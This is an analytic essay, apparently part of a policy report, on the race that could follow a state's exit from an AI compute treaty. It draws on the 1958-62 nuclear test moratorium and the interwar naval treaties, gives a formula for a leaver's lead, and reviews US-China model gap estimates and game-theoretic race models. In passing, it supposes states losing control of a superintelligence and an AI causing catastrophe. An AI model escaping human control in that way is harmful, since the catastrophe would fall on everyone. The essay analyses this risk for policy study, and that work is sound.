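The Soviet Union's announcement at the end of March 1958 that it was halting its nuclear tests put the United States under great political pressure to stop too, according to the National Security Archive. In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October while the two governments negotiated a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to the talks but not to the suspension, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that September and continued until 3 November. Both sides then stopped testing for almost three years, although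 no treaty required them to.

Ogle (1985) describes the American side of what followed in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*. William Ogle, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who had helped run the tests, wrote the history for officials who might one day have to restart them. After the 1958 suspension, the United States dismantled most of the complex infrastructure for testing in Nevada and the Pacific. The military task force that ran the Pacific tests was already weakening in early 1959 and no longer existed by early 1961.

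The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961. In 65 days it carried out 45 tests, 14 of them larger than a megaton, including the most powerful bomb ever exploded. The White House complained that the tests had come "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", in a statement archived by The American Presidency Project.

At a meeting on 22 November, Herbert Scoville of the Central Intelligence Agency said that the Soviet Union had probably been arranging the logistics for its tests since the spring and had begun the heavy build-up in the north in about July. He added that design work had continued vigorously since 1958. The minutes are in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. If Scoville was right, the Soviet Union had been preparing its test sites for perhaps five months before the United States began to respond.

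The first American response was quick. President John F. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the United States carried out one in Nevada ten days later. It could do this partly because the first bomb was small and it had already made some preparations. Ogle describes efforts in late 1959 to keep the Nevada site ready to test at 90 days' notice, and planning for new tests was under way by the middle of 1961.

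Underground tests could not replace the above-ground tests the United States had given up in 1958. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told the November meeting that underground testing was going much more slowly than expected and yielding poorer measurements. Larger bombs needed holes up to 2,000 feet deep, and after one explosion workers dug for almost two months to recover an adequate sample. In a letter to Kennedy a week later, also in the Office of the Historian's volume, Seaborg argued that progress on most kinds of weapon required tests above ground. The weapons laboratories had strong reasons to want such tests, and McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, was not wholly convinced. He wrote "Of course it can be done" beside Seaborg's account of the difficulties of testing large bombs underground.

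The United States was slow to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere, for political as well as practical reasons. Kennedy had pledged when he took office not to resume them, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and fallout was unpopular everywhere. Seaborg's committee examined 49 possible tests, recommended at least 27, and aimed to begin on 1 April 1962. It did not yet know where to hold them, since using Eniwetok, the old Pacific site, raised political difficulties and Christmas Island might not be available. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported that early in 1962 Kennedy was still promising a decision within a month. The tests ran from April to November.

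The Soviet head start was two weeks if one counts any nuclear test, but nearly eight months if one counts only the large atmospheric tests that mattered most to the weapons designers. The Soviet series ended before the first American atmospheric test of 1962. Similarly, a state that followed its rival out of an AI treaty might train a model just above the old limit within days and announce that it had answered its rival, yet need many more months to assemble the people and equipment for the largest runs.

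In November 1961, Seaborg worried most that even a signed treaty would not stop the Soviet Union from secretly preparing another series of tests. Officials at a meeting that month could think of nothing to add to the draft treaty that would prevent this. One of them suggested that the United States make its own preparations. Seaborg didn't think that was feasible, and Bundy agreed that it would be difficult for the country to prepare for tests it had promised by treaty not to conduct. A few months later, Kennedy demanded inspections for test preparations as well as for tests.

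Kennedy (1963), in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, said that the United States was keeping its ability to resume nuclear testing "at any time" and would never again accept an indefinite moratorium. The treaty concluded later that year banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The United States accompanied it with a policy called Safeguard C, which required the country to stay ready to resume the tests the treaty banned.

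Staying ready to resume atmospheric tests proved difficult even with an official programme and continued underground tests. In a 1985 foreword to Ogle's history, John Foster wrote that underground testing maintained only a small fraction of what the country would need to test in the atmosphere again. Foster and Ogle's editors wanted more readiness, so they had reason to stress its decline. Their point still applies to a compute cap, because engineers who train small, permitted models would practise only part of what a frontier run requires. A government could keep a dedicated team and a stock of chips on standby for the rest, but its rivals might struggle to tell that team from the start of a sprint.

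## Whether the first state to leave keeps its lead

A four-month head start doesn't guarantee a four-month lead, because the rival may have been ahead when the first state left, may move faster once it starts, or may copy what the first state has built.

### A formula for the lead

Once the follower has restarted, the first state's lead is:

lead = g + t − k(t − h) − d

The lead is measured in months of the first state's own progress. A lead of four months means the follower's best AI is as good as the first state's was four months earlier.

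- g, the gap at exit, is how far ahead the first state was on the day it left. It is negative if the first state was behind.
- t is the number of months since the exit. For simplicity, the first state restarts on the day it leaves, so it has also made t months of progress.
- h is the head start, so the follower has been working for t − h months.
- k is the follower's relative speed. If k is 1.2, the follower covers in ten months the ground that took the first state twelve.
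- d is what the follower gains by copying, for example by stealing a model.

Suppose two states are level when one leaves the treaty, and the other restarts work four months later without copying the first. If they work at the same speed, the first state's lead t months after its exit is t − (t − 4), so it stays four months ahead for as long as both continue. If the follower is 20% faster, the lead after it restarts is t − 1.2(t − 4), or 4.8 − 0.2t, and the follower draws level 24 months after the exit. A state that was seven months behind when it left would still be three months behind when its rival restarted, and at equal speed it would never get ahead.

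The table adds a few variations, all with a head start of four months. A minus sign means that the first state is behind.

| First state at exit | Follower's speed (k) | Copying (d) | Lead after 12 months | Lead after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Level | 1.2 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Level | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 months behind | 1 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 7 months behind | 1.2 | 0 | −4.6 | −7 |
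| 7 months ahead | 0.8 | 0 | 12.6 | 15 |

A head start is a one-time gain, so a faster follower eventually erases it. A follower that is 20% faster gains 2.4 months every year, so it would cancel a four-month head start within two years and an eight-month one within four. If a state leaves while seven months behind such a rival, a four-month head start would narrow the gap to three months, but the gap would be back to seven within two years.

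Copying can't take the follower past the model it copies, so d can't be larger than the lead. If the follower copies each new model as it appears, a higher k describes the effect better than a single value of d.

The gap when a state leaves may also differ from the gap when the states signed. If a treaty let everyone train up to a limit above today's best models, the state that was behind could reach the limit too, and g would shrink towards zero. Scher and colleagues propose a much lower limit. The leading state would then keep its better models throughout the treaty, and the other could narrow the gap mainly through better methods, which their draft treaty also restricts.

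### How far China is behind the United States

No two states have run rival AI sprints, so the only measured gaps are between companies. Governments and companies already consider these gaps very important. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argued that democracies can slow AI down only by as much as they lead China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes this argument and reports that people in Washington who wanted a larger lead could not say how large it needed to be.

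Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. For each day since 2023, it calculated how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It reached 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was more than eight months. Finke assumes the seven-month average when he considers what states would want from a treaty.

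Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them), while the leading American ones are closed. The lag of open models behind closed ones is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged four months over the first five months of 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the difference in their scores could plausibly be due to chance. When it required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in scores was eight points on the index, about as much as OpenAI gained between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart.

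The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates how capable AI models are from the tasks they solve. It assumes that a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), then chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. In April 2026, CAISI used this method on DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older (CAISI, 2026).

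DeepSeek V4 Pro looked only two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report. Developers can prepare for well-known public tests, deliberately or not, and CAISI included two tests whose contents are not public. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of hard science questions, and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a hidden software test that CAISI built, they scored 44% and 78%.

CAISI repeated the exercise in July for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched it overall to an American model from December 2025, and on hacking to one from February 2026.

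The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated computer networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. On the short tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed like the best models released four months before it. On the 20-hour attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it warns against applying its results to other capabilities.

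| Source | What it compared | Date of the data | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | American and Chinese models, general index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, nine tests | April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | July 2026 | About 6 overall, about 4 on hacking |
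| AISI | Open and closed models, hacking only | July 2026 | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |

An eight-month gap can look tiny as a difference in test scores. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. CAISI found the eight-month gap a month later. The two findings are compatible because the last few percentage points on a test can take many months to gain.

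Politicians and officials also disagree about the size of the American lead. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, put it at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). President Trump said in September that it was at least a year.

The gap also changes with every release. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September on one widely used index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). All the models that overtook it were American. The gap may have widened again by late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between the newest GLM model and Claude Opus 5.5, and notes that Anthropic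 has since released a better model.

If a treaty froze a gap of this size, g would be about 7 for the United States and about −7 for China. If both countries then moved at the same speed, China would need a head start of more than seven months to take the lead by leaving first. It might get almost no head start if it announced its exit and the treaty had left the chips in place.

### How fast a follower could move

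The gap has widened and narrowed since 2023 but has not closed. Over the whole period, Chinese developers must have advanced at roughly the American pace, which corresponds to a k of about 1. But that figure includes what they gained by copying American models, renting foreign chips and reading published research, and nobody has measured k and d separately.

The copying may be substantial. The Korea Times reported that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on it. Tom's Hardware suggests that the Chinese lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine if American companies block distillation and Chinese ones lose access to rented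 chips. By that estimate, distillation and rented chips together are saving Chinese companies three to six months, although the article doesn't show how it calculated its figure.

Some capabilities may be easier to copy than others. Kimi K3 was near the top of the general rankings in July, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest models at hacking. The Decoder sees this as support for the accusation that Kimi K3 was distilled from other models. One possible reason for the gap is that American companies restrict what their models will do for would-be hackers, which leaves fewer answers to learn from. If so, a follower that relied on copying could be two months behind at writing software and a year behind at a skill with more military value.

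A follower can also reach a given level of capability with less computation than the leader needed, because methods have improved in the meantime. Researchers call this catch-up algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for some of the models it ranks allow a rough calculation. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3 beat its score in Epoch's ranking 21 months later with about a sixth as many. In November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then less than nine months old, with about an eighth of that model's training compute.

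The computation needed to reach a fixed level halves about every eight months according to the DeepSeek comparison, and about every three according to the Kimi comparison. A state seven months behind would need a little over half the computation the leader had used at the first rate, or a fifth at the second. Two pairs of models are a poor basis for a general rate, and some of the saving may come from distillation.

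More efficient methods help a follower reach the leader's earlier level, but they help it much less to overtake, because the leader can use them too, probably on more chips. So k may be well above 1 while a state is far behind, then fall towards 1 or below it as the state gets close.

Chips would probably limit China's speed more than anything else. Qian argues that China's supposed advantages matter little at the frontier. Its plentiful electricity is of little use for AI without advanced chips and memory. Chinese companies have access to plenty of raw data, but American developers now devote more of their computation to the later stages of training, which need specialised data that Chinese companies still buy from others. Chinese companies also have small staffs; at the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.

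Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at a low precision, according to Tom's Hardware, and Nvidia's Rubin performs 5 × 10¹⁶, or 25 times as many. But research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power. American companies had far more computing power than Chinese ones from 2023 to 2025, and their lead in AI still didn't grow without limit.

So k would probably be below 1 if the United States left an AI treaty and China followed, and above 1 if China left and the United States followed. The size of the difference is uncertain, and a treaty that lasted long enough for China to build up its own chip industry could reverse the difference.

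### Why secret national projects might be further apart, or closer

Today's gaps exist in an unusually open market. Chinese developers can buy access to most of the leading American models, read much of the research behind them and hire people who have worked on them. American developers can download the best Chinese models and study how they work. If both governments moved their best work into secret projects, most of this would stop. A follower's d would fall to whatever its spies could steal, and its k would fall too, because it would have to rediscover what it can now read in published research. Whichever state was ahead would probably extend its lead.

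But a government could also do things that companies can't. In both the United States and China, chips are now divided among competing developers that repeat much of each other's work. A national project could pool its country's chips. The measured gaps compare the best American company with the best Chinese company, so they don't show which country would gain more from pooling. A stolen model could also be worth more than years of distillation, since a thief gets the whole model rather than a sample of its answers.

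Secrecy might slow the United States in a way that it wouldn't slow China. Qian reports that researchers from China made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Most seem to stay. Of 100 such researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. In a sprint, the United States would have to decide whether to let them work on its most secret systems. Excluding them would slow American work and might send some of them back to China, where they would speed up Chinese work.

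Two secret projects might release nothing, and then nobody could measure the lead, because Epoch AI, AISI and CAISI all depend on models they can obtain and test. Epoch AI warns that closed developers already don't always release their most capable models, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one. Each government would have to estimate its lead from intelligence reports about the other's chips, electricity and staff, and both could believe they were behind.

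### When a lead of a few months becomes more important

The formula measures the lead in time, but a government would care about the difference in what the two states' systems can do. That difference can grow even if the lead in months stays constant.

If the follower's best AI improves along the same path as the first state's, four months behind, the gap in capability stays the same only if capability rises in a straight line. Suppose instead that better AI does more and more of the research, so that the first state's rate of progress doubles every year, and that the follower goes through the same acceleration four months later. The follower stays four months behind, but the gap in capability grows. After one year it equals about 7 months of progress at the speed at the time of the exit, after two years about 14, and after three about 29.

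A lead of a few months can already matter on some tasks. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 had roughly 12 times its odds of solving a given task, by CAISI's scale. If progress accelerated, four months would cover more steps on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's staircase of capability levels. A follower would therefore gain far more by stealing the newest model late in such a race than at the start.

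AI developers disagree with some outside researchers about how strong this effect is. Amodei wrote in his September essay that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, was starting to happen across the industry. He has inside knowledge of his own company's work, but the company benefits when people believe progress is rapid. In the same month, Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining.

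Feedback is self-sustaining if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to make the next improvement of the same size arrive sooner, without extra chips or staff. If one doubling of capability took 12 months and each later doubling took 20% less time than the last, the doublings would take 12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on, and any number of them would fit into 60 months. Physical limits would eventually stop the process, but before they did, a state four months ahead could be several doublings ahead. If each doubling instead took 25% longer than the last, they would take 12 months, 15 months, 18.75 months and so on, and there would be no such runaway.

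Amodei and Cunningham et al. could both be right, since AI can speed up research a good deal without setting off self-sustaining feedback. Without that feedback, progress still depends on adding chips and people, and the state that can add more of them has a good chance of overcoming a rival's head start. If self-sustaining feedback began during a sprint, the state then in front might keep its lead even against a rival with more chips.

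### Japan and the naval treaties

The treaties that limited the world's largest navies between the world wars ended because one party left, and the race that followed lasted long enough to show who gained from it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain equal tonnage in battleships and in aircraft carriers, and allowed Japan 60% as much as either. A 1930 treaty signed in London extended the limits to smaller warships and gave Japan about 70% of the American tonnage in several classes.

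Many Japanese officers considered the ratio an insult. But Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had accepted it in Washington, thought that Japan could not win a building race against a country with so much more industry, and that a limit on American ships was worth accepting a limit on Japan's. By the early 1930s the officers who disagreed with him controlled naval policy.

On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. One party's notice ended the treaty for all of them, but not before the end of 1936, when the 1930 London Naval Treaty was also due to expire. In January 1936 Japan walked out of a conference on replacing the two treaties because the United States and Britain would not agree to equal fleets. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that March. It limited the size of ships but not their number, and it let the signatories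 build larger ships if countries outside the treaty did.

All the parties became free at the same time, with two years' warning, so Japan had almost no legal head start. But it had used the time to prepare. In 1934 Japanese designers began work on battleships of about 64,000 tons, when the treaty limit was 35,000. Japan began building the first, the *Yamato*, on 4 November 1937. The United States had started its first new battleship, the *North Carolina*, eight days earlier, and had it in service eight months before the *Yamato*. The *Yamato* was much more powerful, and Japan hid its size so well that American intelligence badly underestimated it. A count of new battleships would have shown the United States slightly ahead, so outsiders can badly misjudge a race when one side's programme is secret.

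Congress expanded the American fleet in stages:

| American law | What it authorised | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 1934 | Building up to the treaty limits | Years of building below the limits |
| May 1938 | About 20% more tonnage | Japan had invaded China in 1937 |
| June 1940 | About 11% more | Germany was defeating France |
| July 1940 | About 70% more, or 1.3 million tons | France had surrendered |

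The American build-up was only partly a response to Japan's exit. The 1934 law came nine months before Japan gave notice, and the largest expansion followed a German victory in Europe. But the end of the treaties removed the limits that had stopped the United States from using its much larger industry, and Congress could not have authorised the later increases while those limits were in force.

At first Japan appeared to have done well. Late in 1941 its fleet had reached about 70% of American tonnage, above the 60% limit on battleships that it had resented. But its naval planners could see what American shipyards were building, and expected the ratio to fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. Even if Japan had built nothing, the American fleet would have had to more than double for the ratio to fall that far. In the formula, k was close to 1 while the United States built slowly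 and far above 1 once it built quickly.

The forecast affected how Japan used its existing strength. Some of its naval leaders argued that if war with the United States was coming, it should start before the new ships were ready. An American oil embargo in the summer of 1941 added to the pressure, since the fleet would soon run short of fuel, and Japan attacked in December. The war made the projected ratios for 1943 and 1944 obsolete because they assumed peacetime building. Still, a state that expects to lose its lead has a reason to use it while it lasts.

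AI differs from warships in one way that could help a follower and another that could help the first state to leave. A battleship took three or four years to build, which gave the country with more shipyards time to make up for a slow start. A state with enough chips could train a frontier model in months, so a follower with more chips might catch up much sooner. But AI systems, unlike battleships, could help design their successors. If they became good enough at AI research, a short lead might be decisive, whereas Japan would have had to stay ahead for several years.

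## How several simultaneous national efforts affect safety

How much of its lead a state could use to make its AI safer would depend on how many rivals it had and how close they were. Two models of whether a shared risk would keep states from racing at all, Roussel and colleagues' and Tan's, leave this out because in both the AI is equally dangerous whether one state races or two. In other models, the danger depends on the competition.

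### A race in which precautions cost speed

The best known of these models comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and a team can be a company or a national project. Three numbers describe each team:

- Capability, c, is how fast the team could work if it took no precautions.
- Safety, s, is the level of precaution it chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).
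- Enmity, e, is how much it dislikes a rival's victory. At 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it.

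Suppose every team knows how capable the others are. The most capable team, the leader, would like to take full precautions, but the second team might then win by taking fewer. Call the gap in capability between them Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only with a safety level just below s − Δ, because it has to drop enough precautions to make up for the gap. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore undercuts the leader if:

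s − Δ > (1 − e)s

This is the same as s > Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't provoke the second team:

s = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e

For example, suppose the leader's capability is 0.8 and the second team's is 0.6, a gap of 0.2. At enmity 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. At enmity 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. At enmity 0.2 or below, the leader takes full precautions.

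At enmity 1, the second team gains nothing from the leader's success, so it would drop every precaution if that were enough to win. The leader can then take only as many precautions as its lead in capability allows without losing the race. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach this point gradually, as each cuts its precautions a little in response to the others.

### How much danger each extra racer adds

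Armstrong and colleagues calculate an average risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is 1, the average gap between the best and second-best of n teams is 1/(n + 1). At enmity 1, the leader's safety equals this gap, so the average risk of disaster is 1 − 1/(n + 1), which is two-thirds with two teams and five-sixths with five.

These figures follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. For instance, setting µ to 1 means that dropping all precautions speeds a team up as much as raising its capability from the lowest possible level to the highest.

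| Teams racing | Average risk at enmity 1 | Average risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% |
| 4 | 80% | 61% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |

In the model, a team with no rivals takes full precautions because it gains nothing by hurrying, so adding a second team raises the risk most. At enmity 1, the second team adds 67 percentage points to the risk, the third adds 8 and the fifth adds 3. If the model is roughly right, the first state to race in response to a withdrawal would add much more risk than any that followed.

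A newcomer's effect on safety depends on where it ranks. Only the gap between the top two teams affects the leader's choice, so a newcomer weaker than both changes nothing. One that ranks second narrows the gap and adds danger, while one that overtakes everybody can reduce the danger. If the two strongest teams have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the leader's safety at enmity 1 is 0.1, but a newcomer with a capability of 0.9 would have a safety of 0.3. On average, newcomers narrow the gap, which is why the risks in the table rise, but each additional team is less likely to affect it. The third team to join has a two-in-three chance of ranking in the top two, and the tenth has a one-in-five chance.

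If the United States were seven months ahead of China, it could spend up to seven months on safety without being overtaken. A sprint by a country two years behind the United States would not shorten that time, but a sprint by a country two months behind would cut it to two months.

If a treaty let the weaker state catch up to a common limit and then collapsed, the race that followed would begin with almost no gap between the states, which is the most dangerous case in the model.

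National sprints might reduce the number of racers, since a government could merge its country's competing companies into one project. Armstrong and colleagues consider merging teams the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. But two rival governments might dislike each other's success far more than two companies do. In the table, five teams at enmity 0.5 face almost the same risk as two teams at enmity 1. Replacing five companies with two hostile national projects might therefore do little to reduce the risk.

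Safety also depends heavily on µ, because raising µ has the same effect here as lowering enmity by the same proportion. If full precautions delayed a project by a few weeks and rivals were usually months apart, µ would be large, and even a hostile race could be fairly safe. If full precautions delayed it by ten years, µ would be close to zero and every team would take almost no precautions. If Scher and colleagues are right that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, the necessary work could take far longer than any likely lead.

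Rushing would also leave the racers themselves worse off. With two teams at enmity 1, each has a one-in-two chance of winning, and the winner's AI has a one-in-three chance of being safe, so each team's expected payoff is one-sixth. If both could commit to full precautions, each team's expected payoff would be one-half.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the same model to study a promise by every racer to give away part of its gains if it wins. Such a promise leaves less to fight over, so it works like lower enmity. If the racers pledge half the gains to causes that each of them values at 80% of a victory of its own, an enmity of 1 falls to an effective 0.56, and a leader with a gap of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.36. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise, which would be a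 serious problem if the winner were a state with superintelligence.

### What the racers know about each other

If inspections ended along with the treaty, each state would know less about its rivals' progress. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that ignorance can make a race safer. They compared teams that know everyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that don't know even their own. In 2013 they thought the last case was close to reality, because researchers knew their resources but not how hard it would be to build a powerful AI.

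With total ignorance, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth es to it, so it gains x × es/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, an expected loss of x/n. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en), or at full precautions if µ/(en) is more than 1. The table gives the average risks when µ is 1.

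| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk in every row of the table, but they can lower it when capability matters much more than skipping precautions and each team knows only its own capability. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the average risk from 3% to 1.3%. This happens because a team that knows it is strong takes full precautions, only weak teams skimp on them, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. If all the teams knew each other's capabilities, the same change would raise the risk from 10% to 22%, because more teams make a close contest at the top more likely.

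Secrecy may not make a real race safer. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), shows that the benefit of secrecy depends on an extreme assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' model, that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. The draft instead studies a two-team race in which a higher score only improves the odds of winning.

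How much cutting corners improves a racer's chances of winning depends on m, a measure of how decisive the race is. In a common formula, a racer whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)). If d is 0.1, that racer is almost certain to win when m is 100, but has a 73% chance when m is 10 and a 52% chance when m is 1. Racers gain less from cutting corners as m falls, and Emery and colleagues find that less decisive races are generally safer.

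Knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. Racers may compete less if they learn they are far apart, but may cut corners to get ahead if they learn they are close. Emery and colleagues find that publishing capabilities makes the race more dangerous only when it is highly decisive. When the race is more moderately decisive, it is often safer for both sides to know, because everyone except close rivals can be more careful.

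AI development seems unlikely to be as decisive as Armstrong and colleagues assume, because its pace depends partly on research ideas that may or may not work. That makes the loss of inspections more worrying. Ignorant racers in these models also form accurate estimates on average, but real governments might not. A government that overestimated its rival would cut more corners on safety than it needed to, and both governments could make that mistake after a treaty ended.

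### When the losers are dangerous too

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a state could also lose control of a less advanced AI. If each project had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19% with two projects and 41% with five, even if competition did not make any of them less careful. A weak newcomer that the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model could ignore would therefore still add danger if its AI could do great harm.

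In Emery and colleagues' model, the overall risk depends on both racers' precautions. For plausible settings, the danger rises as more of it depends on the loser's precautions, because the loser is usually the weaker racer and weaker racers cut more corners. Each racer also has a reason to leave safety to the other, just as countries may leave cutting carbon emissions to others.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) makes almost the opposite assumption, that a team which cuts corners endangers only itself. Teams develop AI over a number of rounds, and in each round a team develops either safely, which takes extra resources, or unsafely, which is faster and takes none. According to Bova and colleagues, this line of work has generally found that without outside incentives, competitors often ignore safety in the hope of winning.

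The payoffs can cover any number of teams. Each round, the teams divide a benefit b in proportion to their speed. If k of N teams develop safely at a cost of c, and unsafe teams move v times as fast, the payoffs are:

Safe: b/(k + v(N − k)) − c

Unsafe: vb/(k + v(N − k))

With b = 4, c = 1 and v = 1.5, if every team is careful, two teams earn 1 each per round, four earn nothing, and five lose 0.2 each. Abandoning caution while the others stay careful gains a team 1.4 when there are two teams and about 1.3 when there are five. In this example, adding teams lowers the payoff from being careful without increasing the gain from abandoning caution.

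The better assumption depends on the kind of accident. A state that rushed might mainly hurt itself if its model failed or a rival stole it. If it lost control of a superintelligence, everyone would suffer, including states that had been careful.

### How people behaved in a small race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that racers calculate their best move, which people may not do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a simple race for money. They recruited 471 people online and analysed data from 338, of whom 44% were South African.

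Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half steps and paid 1.4 units more that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

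Only a winner risked losing everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Even at the highest maximum risk, a player could gain by choosing Unsafe once. If both players always chose Safe in a nine-round race, each would get 59 units. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize but face a 10% chance of losing it, and would get about 99 units on average.

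In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time from the second round on, both in the group with a maximum risk of 90% and in the group with a maximum of 60%. The researchers had predicted, in a plan registered before the experiment, that people would play Safe more often at 90%. In a third group, added later with a maximum of 10%, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. Participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a gambling task, did not predict their choices in the race.

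The opponent's previous choice was a better predictor of what a player chose. In the fullest statistical model, if a player had chosen Safe in the previous round and neither player was unusually far ahead, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. But some pairs may have taken more risks throughout. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for differences between pairs in a separate analysis, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and could have been due to chance.

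The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

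The findings about rivals and falling behind came from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance, and the two researchers caution against reading these findings as cause and effect. The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it can't show how much competition increased risk-taking. Players could not hurt anyone else by taking risks, and the most a player could lose was a few pounds. The experiment is modest evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking, and weaker evidence that being behind makes them reckless.

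### The same race among language models

A month later, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had AI language models play the game. They describe the work as exploratory, and how models play a game is poor evidence of how governments would act.

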